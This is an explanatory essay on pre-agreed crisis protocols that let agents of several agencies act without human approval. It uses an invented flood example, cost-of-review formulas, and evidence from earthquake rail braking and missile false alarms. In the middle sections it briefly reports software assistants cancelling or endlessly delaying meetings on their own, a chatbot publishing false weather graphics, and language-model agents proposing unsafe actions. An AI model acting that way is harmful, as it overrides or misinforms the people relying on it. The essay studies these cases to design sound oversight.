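# Pre-committed crisis protocols for autonomous agents of several agencies, and the risk of escalation without human review

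## What a pre-committed protocol is, and the flood example used throughout

A pre-committed crisis protocol is a set of rules that several organisations agree on before a crisis. The rules specify what action each organisation's software takes when a stated condition is met. The software then acts immediately, without waiting for a meeting. A dam operator, a power company, a hospital group and a county government might adopt such a protocol for floods so that they can respond faster and coordinate their actions. The danger is that one organisation's automatic action triggers another's, and the response escalates before anyone with authority has judged whether it should.

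### The terms

An *agent* is software that observes, decides and acts through tools or equipment without a person directing each step. Some agents follow fixed rules, such as a controller that starts a pump every time a float switch closes. Others run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent's output as a sample from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different answers. Such agents also exchange messages in ordinary language, and the meaning can drift over several rounds even when no single step contains an obvious error. People who sign a protocol can therefore predict what the pump controller will do more reliably than what the language-model agent will do, unless other software restricts the language-model agent to a short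 list of permitted actions.

An *agency* is an organisation with its own authority and its own agents. It can be a public body, a utility, a hospital network, a company or an armed service. No agency can reprogram another agency's agents or order that agency to accept a risk, so the agencies have to agree on the rules.

A *trigger* is the observable condition that starts an action under the protocol, such as a river gauge reading above a set level. It is an imperfect sign of a crisis. For example, debris may make a gauge read high on a dry day. An action triggered when there is no crisis is a *false activation*.

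People can supervise an agent in two ways. An agent with a *human in the loop* acts only after a person approves, while an agent with a *human on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. If the duty officer does not answer the phone, only the second agent acts. Either arrangement works only within the *review window*, the time between the trigger and the last moment when a person's decision can still change the outcome.

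Practitioners often use "in the loop" more loosely. In *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, a study based on workshops with US emergency managers and other experts, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) take the phrase to mean that AI augments human judgment and that public officials remain accountable for the decisions. But an official can be accountable for an action she had no chance to stop, so a protocol needs the narrower meaning. The "checkpoints" in Luo and Leon-Garcia's *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) are closer to it, because execution pauses there until a person gives permission or other input.

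Keeping a person in the loop also takes staff. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, according to Greenberg and Anderson, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Large agencies face this problem too. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

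The word "escalate" causes more trouble than any of these, because it has two meanings that pull in opposite directions. Software designers use it for passing a case to a person; Luo and Leon-Garcia, for instance, describe a component that decides whether to "escalate" an agent's request to a human. In the study of conflict it means that a confrontation is growing. A clause reading "the agent may escalate without approval" could thus permit an agent to phone the duty engineer, or permit it to open the floodgates wider. Separate words remove the ambiguity:

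- *Referral* is the passing of a decision to a person.
- *Escalation* is a rise in the force, scope or irreversibility of a response: a larger release from a dam, an alert that takes in a second town, a shutdown that needs days to undo.
- *Unreviewed escalation* is escalation that takes effect before any person with authority has judged it.

Referral does not by itself prevent unreviewed escalation, since an agent may refer a decision and keep acting while it waits. Signing the protocol does not count as review either, because the signatories judged a rule for a class of cases they could imagine, not the specific response to the current crisis.

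### Why agencies commit in advance, and what it costs them

The plainest reason to commit in advance is to save time. A river can rise while four agencies are still getting their duty officers onto one call, and the officers then start by arguing about the facts. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that response organisations often work in silos and so lack a complete picture of an incident. Emergency managers in the workshops that Greenberg and Anderson describe recalled disasters in which failures of public warning led to significant loss of life, and many now focus on warning people faster.

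Agencies that decide separately can also contradict each other. Grist, a US climate news outlet, reports that in 2016 two adjacent California counties issued evacuation notices for the same wildfire, one "voluntary" and the other "mandatory". Each county may have had sound reasons, but a family near the county line had two different instructions. Under a shared rule, both counties would have given the same instruction for the same conditions.

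In one jurisdiction, an official told Greenberg and Anderson, there is no shared emergency fund, so each department pays for whatever it sends, and there is a good deal of negotiation during the incident. Only one of the 14 jurisdictions in those workshops named this as a major difficulty, so it may not be typical. Incident command, the standing scheme that puts one person in charge at an emergency, partly settles who does what, but it does not specify what software does before that person gives a first order.

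Agencies already have plans, some of them too many. One city in the same study keeps more than 100, and another participant remarked that leafing through a 120-page plan during an incident is "not ideal". A plan advises people, who then decide. A protocol acts, and other agencies can arrange their own work around it: a hospital that knows at what river level the power company will cut the supply can start its generators beforehand. (States also bind themselves in advance to deter an opponent, but agencies that share a purpose have no need to frighten each other.)

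The drawback is that people who had not seen this crisis wrote the rule. Experienced emergency managers expect events to differ from the plan and adjust for the difference themselves. Participants told Greenberg and Anderson that they adapt their plans when they face an actual threat, and one said, "The plan is nothing, planning is everything." An automatic rule omits this adaptation unless the people who write it provide for it.

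A category defined for one hazard can be wrong for another, as happened in Montecito, California. A few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017, heavy rain threatened the burnt hillsides. Santa Barbara County, in Grist's account, sent alerts to everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" for wildfires and told them to prepare to leave. Most of them should have left immediately. The mudslide killed 23 people and injured more than 160. Software did not cause this, and some residents stayed because they did not want to evacuate twice in a month. But a protocol that had stored the fire zones as its list of recipients would have made the same error faster, without anyone checking whether those zones were right for a mudslide.

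The people who wrote a rule may also have left by the time it runs. One emergency manager told Greenberg and Anderson that his jurisdiction was ready for an incident because someone had built the capability years earlier, and that the people who really understood it were from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago".

### The flood

The flood example is set in an invented valley, where a reservoir lies above a town. Below the dam, a levee protects a low-lying district of 12,000 people, and pumps lift rain and seepage from the district over the levee into the river. Four agencies have signed a flood protocol with a single trigger, which is a reading of 5 metres on the river gauge above the reservoir. All four agents receive the reading at the same moment, and in the first draft of the protocol they all act without approval.

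| Agency | Kind of agent | Action at the trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water authority | Fixed rules | Opens the spillway gates part of the way and starts the district pumps | To make room in the reservoir before the peak arrives, and to keep the low district dry |
| Grid operator | Fixed rules | Switches off the riverside substation | Water can wreck equipment that is still live |
| Hospital network | Language model | Starts the generators at the riverside hospital and diverts ambulances to other hospitals | The hospital may lose mains power and road access |
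| County emergency office | Language model | Sends an evacuation alert to the 12,000 people in the low district | People need to leave before water covers the roads |

The two language-model agents have some discretion. The hospital network's agent reads reports on free beds and decides where the ambulances go, and the county's agent writes the text of the alert. The other two agents follow their rules exactly.

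The riverside substation feeds the pumps, but nothing in the protocol shows this. The water authority's pages record that the pumps run on mains power, and the grid operator's pages list an industrial customer with a meter number. Each agency described its own equipment in its own terms, and nobody compared the two descriptions. When the gauge reads 5 metres, the water authority's agent starts the pumps and the grid operator's agent cuts their power. The low district starts to flood from inside the levee, the release from the dam raises the river on the other side, and 12,000 people are setting out on the roads in between. Each of the four actions makes sense alone, so a reviewer who reads the protocol agency by agency will approve all of them.

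The response can also escalate. The gates can open fully, the grid operator can switch off the neighbouring substations, the hospital can begin evacuating its patients, and the county can extend the alert to the next town downstream. Any of these steps is an unreviewed escalation if an agent takes it before a person with authority has judged it.

### What is in use in 2026

Much of the equipment in the valley has a counterpart on the market. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could be used in US emergency management. They include software that manages distribution grids, controls water treatment and distribution, or runs local generators when the main grid fails. Most of the products, however, do not help organisations coordinate with each other, and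 Jensen and colleagues call such coordination "weakly automated". They write that tools that plan and carry out multi-step tasks could help emergency managers "in principle". The survey relied mostly on public information about what companies offer and did not observe what any particular jurisdiction uses.

The AI tools that agencies have deployed mostly inform people or draft text for them. The US Department of Energy has used AI from Dataminr since January 2025 to supply information about incidents around its nuclear security sites and other locations, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. In its inventory, the department describes the tool as standing in for a large team. Emergency managers told Greenberg and Anderson that they use language models for research, notes, translation and incident action planning, some through personal accounts.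 One state official had used one to cut the time needed to prepare a federal disaster request from several days to hours.

In the published accounts, people still issue alerts to the public, the fourth action in the flood example. EM1, a company that sells AI software to emergency managers, has contracts with about a hundred government agencies and school districts, and Grist reports that none of them uses it to automate extreme weather alerts. The company's model can improve a clumsy flood warning in seconds, but in a demonstration for Grist it left blanks for the location of the flood and the area to evacuate, which a person still had to fill in. A chatbot may instead fill such gaps with false information. After Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's wind threat graphic, which was meteorologically wrong.

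AI is further along in answering calls than in dispatch, at least in the one dispatch case that Greenberg and Anderson report. Syracuse, New York, uses an AI service for non-emergency 911 calls, and a public employees' union has sued the local government over it. In the dispatch case, a city's public safety organisations are still building software that would automate notifications once a person has approved them.

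Official announcements go further than this. The head of the United Arab Emirates' federal ambulance and civil defence authority says it is "transforming" its operations to use agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence. The drones, rescue rovers and wearable alarms shown at its forum were proofs of concept that still need evaluation and a pilot project before emergency use, according to Gulf News' *New federal authority plans AI ambassadors and smarter firefighting tools*. The US National Guard is exploring AI that spots people in danger and helps direct equipment to them, its chief data and AI officer said in ExecutiveGov's *How the National Guard Is Using AI for Disaster Response*. Outside emergency work, the US State Department intends to "roll out" agents, but the person who wrote a federal audit report on the technology thought it "pretty early to tell" how widely the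 government uses them, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*.

Designs that join several agencies exist as research proposals. The most detailed is Luo and Leon-Garcia's emergency scenario, in which a lead agency runs language-model agents for triage, logistics, field assessment and communication. When a chemical leaks at a building already due for medical evacuation, the controlling software creates a hazardous-materials agent within limits the agency declared beforehand. The new agent cannot identify the chemical, so it finds and consults an agent at a neighbouring agency. Each agency keeps control of its own agents. Routine dispatch continues without approval, but an evacuation order must stop at a checkpoint, where the incident commander has a limited time to respond. In the scenario, the commander approves the order and adds a city block.

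Like a pre-committed protocol, this design fixes permissions and checkpoints in advance. The most important difference for the valley is that the agencies' agents find each other during the incident and have not committed beforehand to what each will do. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small, single-process prototype. They present the scenario as an illustration and do not claim that the design is ready for high-stakes use.

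Other designs differ more from the flood protocol. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), agents use epidemic models to advise regional governments and coordinate across administrative borders, but officials still make the decisions. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes temporary disaster coalitions whose members are not known beforehand. Such coalitions suit a crisis that no one foresaw, but they are close to the opposite of advance commitment, because they give the hospital nothing to rely on before the river rises. The survey *Agentic IoT* (2026) lists further frameworks for detecting disasters and distributing emergency water, also as research.

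A limited search of research papers and news up to October 2026 found no documented operational protocol that connects the language-model agents of several agencies. One may exist unpublished, particularly among armed services or private utilities. Such a protocol would face considerable practical obstacles. Emergency managers from every type of jurisdiction told Greenberg and Anderson that their existing systems often cannot communicate with each other. For now, evidence of how automatic responses interact in a real crisis comes from older automated systems in power grids, aviation, financial markets and missile warning, most of which followed fixed rules.

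## Choosing which actions may run without approval

In the first draft of the flood protocol, all four agents act as soon as the gauge reads 5 metres. Before the agencies sign it, they need to place each action in one of three classes:

- The agent acts at once.
- The agent announces the action, holds it for a fixed time, and then acts unless a person stops it (human on the loop).
- The agent acts only on approval (human in the loop).

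The agencies should decide for each action, rather than for each agent, whether it may run without approval. The hospital network's entry in the draft combines two actions that need different treatment, starting the generators and diverting ambulances.

### Four questions about each action

The review window must be long enough for a person to receive the request, understand it and answer. If it is too short, requiring approval means in practice that the agent never acts in time. The agencies should then choose openly between letting the agent act without approval and leaving the action out of the protocol.

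An action should need approval if the agency cannot undo it or if it can kill people, whatever a cost calculation shows. For example, a grid operator can reconnect a substation within hours, but a dam operator cannot recover released water. If there is too little time for approval, the agencies can look for a milder first step that they can reverse.

Whether an action may run without approval should depend partly on who bears the cost of a false activation. A hospital that starts its generators unnecessarily burns its own fuel, so it can decide alone. If the county evacuates a district for a flood that never comes, residents lose wages and shops lose trade, and little of that appears in the county's budget. The people who would bear these losses should have a say in estimating them.

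If another agency's agent will respond to an action or depend on what it changes, the agencies have to judge the two agents' actions together. In the first draft, switching off the riverside substation does harm even when the flood is real, because it stops the district pumps. A reviewer who only checks whether the flood is real would still approve it. The water authority has to give the pumps another power supply first, and the rest of the example assumes it has done so.

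The table sorts the actions with invented review windows.

| Action | Review window | Can the agency undo it? | Who pays if there is no flood? | Effect on other agencies | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the district pumps | 10 minutes | Yes | Water authority | None | Act at once |
| Start the hospital generators | 10 minutes | Yes | Hospital network | None | Act at once |
| Switch off the substation | 15 minutes | Yes, within hours | Electricity customers | The hospital runs on its generators | Act at once |
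| Divert ambulances | 20 minutes | For later patients only | Patients, other hospitals | Other hospitals rearrange staff and beds | Act unless stopped |
| Send the evacuation alert | 90 minutes | Not once people have left | Residents, shops | Traffic slows the ambulances | Only on approval |
| Open the spillway gates part of the way | 3 hours | No | People downstream | The river rises beside the levee | Only on approval |

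### When review pays

The substation has a review window of 15 minutes, which is long enough for a phone call. Whether the call is worth making depends on what it would cost and what it would prevent. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the crisis is real, given the trigger. It depends on how well the gauge tells a flood from debris.
- *C*: the cost of a false activation.
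- *r*: the share of false activations that the reviewer catches.
- *d*: the loss for each minute of delay in a real crisis.
- *t*: the review time in minutes, which grows when several requests reach one officer at once.
- *m*: the share of real crises in which the reviewer wrongly rejects the action.
- *L*: the loss if no action is taken in a real crisis.

If the agent acts at once, false activations have an expected cost of (1 − p)·C. A reviewer who catches a share r of them saves (1 − p)·r·C. When the crisis is real, however, the review causes a loss of d·t through delay, and in a share m of cases the reviewer says no and the loss L follows. The expected cost of review is therefore p·(d·t + m·L), and review pays when

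(1 − p)·r·C > p·(d·t + m·L)

The formula leaves out the reviewer's salary. It also counts delay in the cases she wrongly rejects, which adds less than 3 to the figures below.

Both examples are invented, with amounts in thousands of dollars. In both, p = 0.7, r = 0.8, d = 10, m = 0.05 and t = 8.

| | Substation | Evacuation alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false activation (C) | 400 | 3,000 |
| Loss if no action is taken (L) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
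| Saving from review | 0.3 × 0.8 × 400 = 96 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 720 |
| Cost of review | 0.7 × (80 + 100) = 126 | 0.7 × (80 + 250) = 231 |
| Better choice | Act at once | Wait for review |
| Review pays if it takes less than | 3.7 minutes | about 78 minutes |

In both cases, wrong rejections cause greater losses than delay does (100 against 80 for the substation, and 250 against 80 for the alert). Giving better information to the officer who answers the phone would therefore help more than a faster phone line.

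The 78 minutes are not a target, because in the formula every minute of delay adds the same loss, while in a real flood the last minutes before water covers the roads add far more than the first. Once the review window has closed, the loss from delay is all of L.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

The formula assumes that the officer answers every request. If alerts cannot go out without an answer, unanswered requests block real alerts as well as false ones. With the figures above, waiting for approval becomes worse than sending every alert immediately when more than about 15% of requests go unanswered.

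*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) studies what an agent should do when a person may not reply. It defines a *transfer-of-control strategy* as a planned sequence of steps in which an agent hands a decision to someone, takes it back, or changes its arrangements with others to buy time. In the paper's notation, H means asking the human, A means the agent decides, and D means changing arrangements to buy time. H(5)A means the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes and then decides alone. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the joint activity, asks again and finally decides.

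To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each. For a strategy that asks first and takes the decision back at time T, the value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt)·[Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time t. Q_H is the expected quality of the person's decision, Q_A is the expected quality of the agent's, and W is what the others lose by waiting. The integral on the left covers cases where the person answers in time, and the remaining term covers cases where she does not.

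No strategy is best in every case. An agent should take a decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the expected benefit of having the person decide instead. If each extra minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, and the person remains equally likely to answer in each minute, the agent should leave the decision with them indefinitely. Floods rarely meet the first condition, because each minute of delay does more harm as the water rises. Buying time is most useful when the person's chance of answering is moderate, because someone who answers quickly does not need the extra time and someone out of reach will not use it.

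The theory grew out of failures in a working system at the University of Southern California, where software assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for a research group. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another followed a learned rule and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

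Scerri and colleagues replaced this version with one that weighed the costs and planned several steps ahead. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The new version never repeated the serious errors of the old one, and its remaining mistakes were typically requests that came a few minutes too early.

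Their model also explains why the five-minute limit failed. Asking first and then acting works well when the agent's judgment is about as good as the person's, but very badly when the person's is ten times better. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting alone and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and acting alone both scored 14.6, and buying time lowered the score to 7.7.

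In this study, a research group tested its own system without a comparison group, and the worst outcome was a lost meeting. The assistants were also not built on language models. The scores therefore don't indicate how agents would perform in a flood, but the failures matter to anyone who writes a time limit into a protocol. A clause such as "If nobody answers within five minutes, the agent acts" is safe only if the agent's decision is good enough.

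For the evacuation alert, the county could ask the duty officer for approval and then, if there is no answer, a deputy. If each misses one request in five, both miss only 4 in 100, provided the storm does not cut off both phones. While waiting for an answer, the county's agent could tell people to prepare to leave. That message is also harmful if people should already be leaving, as in Montecito.

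If neither officer responds, sending the alert has the lower expected loss. Not sending it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 5,000 = 3,500, while sending it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3,000 = 900 from an unnecessary evacuation. A county that still requires approval accepts the larger expected loss and should say so in the protocol.

### Trains that brake on an earthquake warning

Railways in Japan and California let software brake trains when instruments detect an earthquake. This is one of the best-justified cases of acting without waiting for approval, although most of the stops turn out to be unnecessary.

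Earthquake warnings for trains work because an electronic signal travels faster than the shaking. After an earthquake in 1965, Japan's railways placed seismometers every 20 to 25 kilometres along the Shinkansen high-speed line. The system slowed or stopped trains when ground acceleration passed 40 gal, about 4% of gravity. Damage to track is concentrated above 120 gal, three times that threshold.

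In *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network*, Minson, Cochran and colleagues estimated what earthquake early warning could do for BART, the commuter railway of the San Francisco Bay Area. They combined its track layout with 1,000 years of simulated earthquakes and assumed a warning system with no noise or delay, so their results are an upper limit. With a ground acceleration threshold of 40 gal, the average warning was 8.4 seconds, but a train travelling at 50 miles per hour needs about 17 seconds to stop.

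Most trains would therefore still be moving when the shaking arrived. Trains farther away benefit more because they can stop before they reach damaged track. Even partial braking helps, because a slower train is safer. Other protective actions do not help when half finished. Minson and colleagues note that equipment caught halfway into a protected position may be more vulnerable than equipment left alone. Agencies should ask whether hospital patients would likewise be more vulnerable partway through a move than if they had been left in place.

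In the simulation, 78% of the stops were precautionary, meaning that the shaking passed 40 gal somewhere on the network but did not reach 120 gal anywhere. Japan's record is similar. The Shinkansen system stopped trains 100 times in its first 20 years, and the shaking deformed the track in only two of those cases, too slightly to threaten a derailment.

So p is only about 0.22 if the crisis is damaging shaking, far below the 0.7 in the flood example. Automatic braking still makes sense because a needless stop costs so much less than a derailment ($1,000 versus $1.6 million in an illustration by Minson and colleagues). Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would be worth having only if her delay cost less than about 3.5 times as much as a needless stop (0.78 divided by 0.22). No controller could judge the case in 8.4 seconds anyway.

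When an earthquake is detected, the California railway BART lets its computers take a mild, reversible step without approval but leaves the more disruptive one to a person. An alarm bell used to ring in the control centre, and supervisors decided whether to radio the drivers. In 2012 BART connected its computers to the region's seismic stations, so that trains slow automatically to 26 miles per hour. "We're now taking the person out of the loop," its manager of computer systems engineering said in BART's announcement. Supervisors still decide afterwards whether the trains should stop completely.

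Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, first sent earthquake warnings to its train drivers and left the braking to them. Eight months later, in May 2022, it made the braking automatic on one line. It wanted to avoid human error, including slow reactions, according to a case study by ShakeAlert (2022), the public earthquake warning system for the US West Coast. The software can slow a train, or stop it outside tunnels and off bridges, depending on the expected shaking.

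The system covered all of Metrolink's own lines by 2023. *Metrolink’s Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in April 2025 led to the system's first full stops. Three trains stopped, while others slowed down or received only a message. Rodriguez manages the railway's on-board train control, and the article does not show what would have happened without the system. The disruption from a needless slowdown is easier to judge. Metrolink planned to slow trains for several minutes in an October 2026 drill and expected negligible delays, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*.

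Sensors can also report an earthquake that never happened. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, and phones as far away as the Bay Area sounded an alarm. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), communication faults had corrupted the readings of three stations, a fourth had a broken seismometer and a fifth had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals proved insufficient. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), the US Geological Survey's automatic detection reported several more nonexistent earthquakes in March 2026, but these did not set off loud phone alarms.

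Such errors are rare. In *CEEWS*, a presentation on California's warning system, Marty counted 106 true alerts, 3 false ones and 8 missed earthquakes between October 2019 and August 2024. The three false alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong location. So 97% of the alerts were correct, yet 78% of the stops in the railway simulation were unnecessary. An alert can be right about an earthquake that doesn't endanger the track. In the formula, p therefore has to be the chance that the action is needed, which can be much lower than the chance that the event is real.

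The railway evidence applies best to actions that resemble braking, in that the agency can reverse them, they cause little loss, and they run by fixed rules on the agency's own equipment. Starting the hospital's generators is such an action, but opening the spillway gates is not.

An agent built on a language model can also respond to a correct trigger with the wrong action. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that such agents can propose unsafe actions that are hard to anticipate. Suppose a language model controlled the substations and switched off the wrong one in 3 of every 100 real floods, at a loss of 2,000 each time. A reviewer who caught four in five of these errors would save another 34 (0.7 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 2,000). The saving from review would rise from 96 to 130, above its cost of 126, so switching off a substation would no longer belong in the class of actions taken at once.

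Permission should cover a narrowly described action, such as switching off one named substation during a flood, rather than anything the agent thinks the flood requires. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design enforces such limits in software outside the agent, so safety does not depend on the agent's restraint.

### Uncertain inputs and hidden values

The formula's result depends partly on guesses, since nobody knows how many real floods a tired officer would wrongly reject. It also depends on a moral and political choice about what to count as a loss. The agencies can test how much the guesses matter by changing one input at a time until the result changes.

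| Input | Value used | Substation: review starts to pay | Alert: review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crisis is real (p) | 0.7 | below 0.64 | above 0.88 |
| Share of false activations caught (r) | 0.8 | never | below 0.26 |
| Share of real crises rejected (m) | 0.05 | below 0.03 | above 0.19 |
| Cost of a false activation (C) | 400; 3,000 | above 525 | below about 960 |
| Loss if no action is taken (L) | 2,000; 5,000 | below about 1,140 | above about 19,000 |

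For the substation, acting without approval is only slightly better than waiting for review. If p is 0.6 instead of 0.7, review is better, and few agencies could estimate p that precisely. The grid operator might reasonably hold the action for three minutes and then proceed unless someone objects. The answer for the alert stays the same even with much larger errors in most of its inputs.

The loss L is the exception. An L of 5,000 means $5 million, which is very little for a district of 12,000 people if some of them may drown. If the agencies put a price on those deaths and arrive at more than about $19 million, sending the alert at once becomes the better choice under the same formula. Varying the inputs shows that the answer then depends on how the agencies value lives, but it doesn't determine what that value should be. Adding up dollars also hides who loses them, since the savings from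 a utility's undamaged transformer can offset the wages lost by people who left home unnecessarily.

Researchers who use such models face the same difficulty. Minson and colleagues decline to recommend a setting for any real railway. They write that each railway must weigh for itself a needless stop against the danger of damaged track, and that public expectations about safety and reliability are part of that judgment. When Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in their model, small changes had little effect on the assistants' behaviour near the values they had chosen, but altered it sharply elsewhere.

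Some actions should be ruled out before the software weighs its options. Users of the office assistants could forbid particular actions, and the software then had to find the best plan without them, however valuable they looked. It also had to avoid any earlier step that might leave it with only forbidden options. In the valley, a ban on fully opening the gates without approval should likewise rule out any automatic step that could make full opening the only way to save the dam.

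Requiring approval has its own danger, because failing to act may be as deadly as acting wrongly. If the dam is in danger and nobody answers the agent's request to open the gates, the dam could fail while the agent waits. For every action that needs approval, the protocol should therefore name the people who can give it and specify a milder action that the agent may take while it tries to reach them.

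## Setting the triggers

In the flood examples so far, *p*, the chance that the crisis is real given the trigger, has been 0.7. That number depends on how the agencies write the trigger. The first draft of the protocol requires only a reading of 5 metres on one river gauge, which justifies a much lower figure.

### What a trigger has to specify

Software cannot act on a phrase such as "in severe flooding", and people will argue about what it means. A usable trigger has six parts.

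| Part | Example for the valley | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | River level in metres | Agencies dispute whether the flood has begun |
| Named source | The water authority's gauge above the reservoir, read every minute | Agencies act on different readings |
| Threshold | 5.0 metres or higher | Nobody knows when to act |
| Duration | Three readings in a row | One wave or floating branch starts the response |
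| Lower threshold for standing down | Below 4.6 metres for two hours | The response starts and stops repeatedly |
| Expiry date | 30 November 2027 | An outdated threshold stays in force |

The duration delays every action by two minutes, a real cost for the pumps, which have a window of only ten.

Without the lower threshold, a river that wavers between 4.98 and 5.02 metres would repeatedly switch the pumps on and off, and residents would receive alternating alerts and cancellations. The gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call *hysteresis*, should be wider than the river's normal fluctuations. The pumps can stop automatically at the lower level, but a person should decide when residents go home, because the roads may still be blocked after the river falls.

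The expiry date makes the agencies review the trigger level, which is necessary because floods reshape riverbeds. After that date, the agents should refer a high reading to a person rather than ignore it.

The agencies also have to decide what a missing reading means. A gauge may stop reporting because its battery died or because the flood carried it away. Treating a missing reading as a low one would be dangerous, and calling the duty officer takes little effort.

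### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the valley floods on 1 day in 200. The gauge detects 95% of floods and gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. Only about a third of its alarms would then be real.

Over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, there are 100 flood days and 19,900 other days. The gauge detects 95 of the floods and gives 199 false readings, so an alarm is real in 95 of 294 cases, or 32%. In general,

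p = f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·e)

where *f* is the share of days with a flood (the base rate), *s* is the share of floods that the gauge detects, and *e* is the share of other days with a false reading. A small *e* still produces many false alarms when floods are rare.

The base rate of floods changes with the weather. If the agencies switch the trigger on only after a forecast of heavy rain, and 1 in 10 such days brings a flood, 91% of the same gauge's alarms will be real. However, the trigger will be off during any flood that comes without such a forecast.

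Requiring a second gauge to confirm the first gauge's reading also raises *p*. If the two gauges err independently, both detect about 90 of the 100 floods (0.95²), and both give a false reading on the same day only about twice in 55 years (0.01²). About 98% of alarms are then real.

But two gauges on one river can easily fail together. Lightning can damage both, and a faulty software update can shift both readings. Suppose that a fifth of each gauge's false readings come from a cause that affects both. The shared errors then occur on 0.2% of other days and each gauge's separate errors on 0.8%, so both gauges are wrong together on

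0.002 + 0.008² = 0.002064

of other days. That makes 41 joint false readings instead of 2, and *p* falls to 90 / (90 + 41), or about 69%. This is the 0.7 used when the actions were sorted.

Wrongly assuming independence would change who makes the decision. Under the earlier formula, reviewing the evacuation alert costs more than it saves once *p* exceeds 0.88. Agencies that believed the 98% figure would therefore send the alert without asking anyone, although at 69% the duty officer's review is worth its cost. With one gauge and a *p* of 0.32, even the substation would need review, because review would save $218,000 and cost $58,000.

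A trial would probably not expose the mistake. The 41 joint false readings come to fewer than one a year, so a one-year trial would show none almost half the time. The agencies have to look for shared causes by tracing each gauge's power supply, data link, software and maintenance crew. They can also choose a second source that measures something different, such as rainfall upstream, rather than another gauge of the same make.

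### One agency or several

If each agency has its own gauge, the protocol can let any one agency trigger the response or require several to agree. The table compares the rules over the same 20,000 days.

| Rule | Floods missed, of 100 | False activations if gauges err independently | False activations if a fifth of false readings share a cause | Chance that an alarm is real, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
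| One gauge | 5 | 199 | 199 | 32% |
| Either of two | 0.25 | 396 | 357 | 22% |
| Both of two | 9.75 | 2 | 41 | 69% |
| Three of four | 1.4 | fewer than 1 | 40 | 71% |

If either of two agencies can trigger the protocol, it misses almost no floods but runs needlessly six or seven times a year, whereas if both must agree, it misses nearly one flood in ten. These figures are calculated as if the gauges miss floods independently. A single storm can disable both gauges and leave neither agency with an alarm, so the table understates how many floods the "either" rule misses.

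With shared causes, requiring both gauges avoids 316 false activations but misses 9.5 more floods, so it is cheaper if a false activation costs more than about 3% of what a missed flood costs. A false evacuation alert costs 60% as much as a missed flood ($3 million against $5 million), so the county should wait for both gauges before issuing one. For the hospital's generators, the ratio may be 0.1%, if a needless start burns $1,000 of fuel and a failure to start costs $1 million. The same protocol can let either gauge start the generators and still require both for the alert.

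Three of four would be the best rule if the gauges were independent. But some false readings have shared causes, so about 40 false activations remain no matter how many gauges of the same kind the agencies install.

The rule should also count instruments rather than agencies. In the first draft, the four agencies' agents all take their reading from one gauge, so their agreement adds no evidence.

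### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Official reports on two American false alarms show how cross-checks work and where they fail. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, gathered warnings from satellites and radars and passed them to other command posts. The satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and the radars tracked the missile itself, so a disturbance that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes this as a critical design feature.

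Officers judged the warnings in three stages of conference call, each with more senior people than the last. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls at the first stage and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases reached the second stage, caused by a falling rocket body, a test scenario, a Soviet training launch and a failed chip. None reached the third, which would have included the president. Because real attacks are so rare, even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms.

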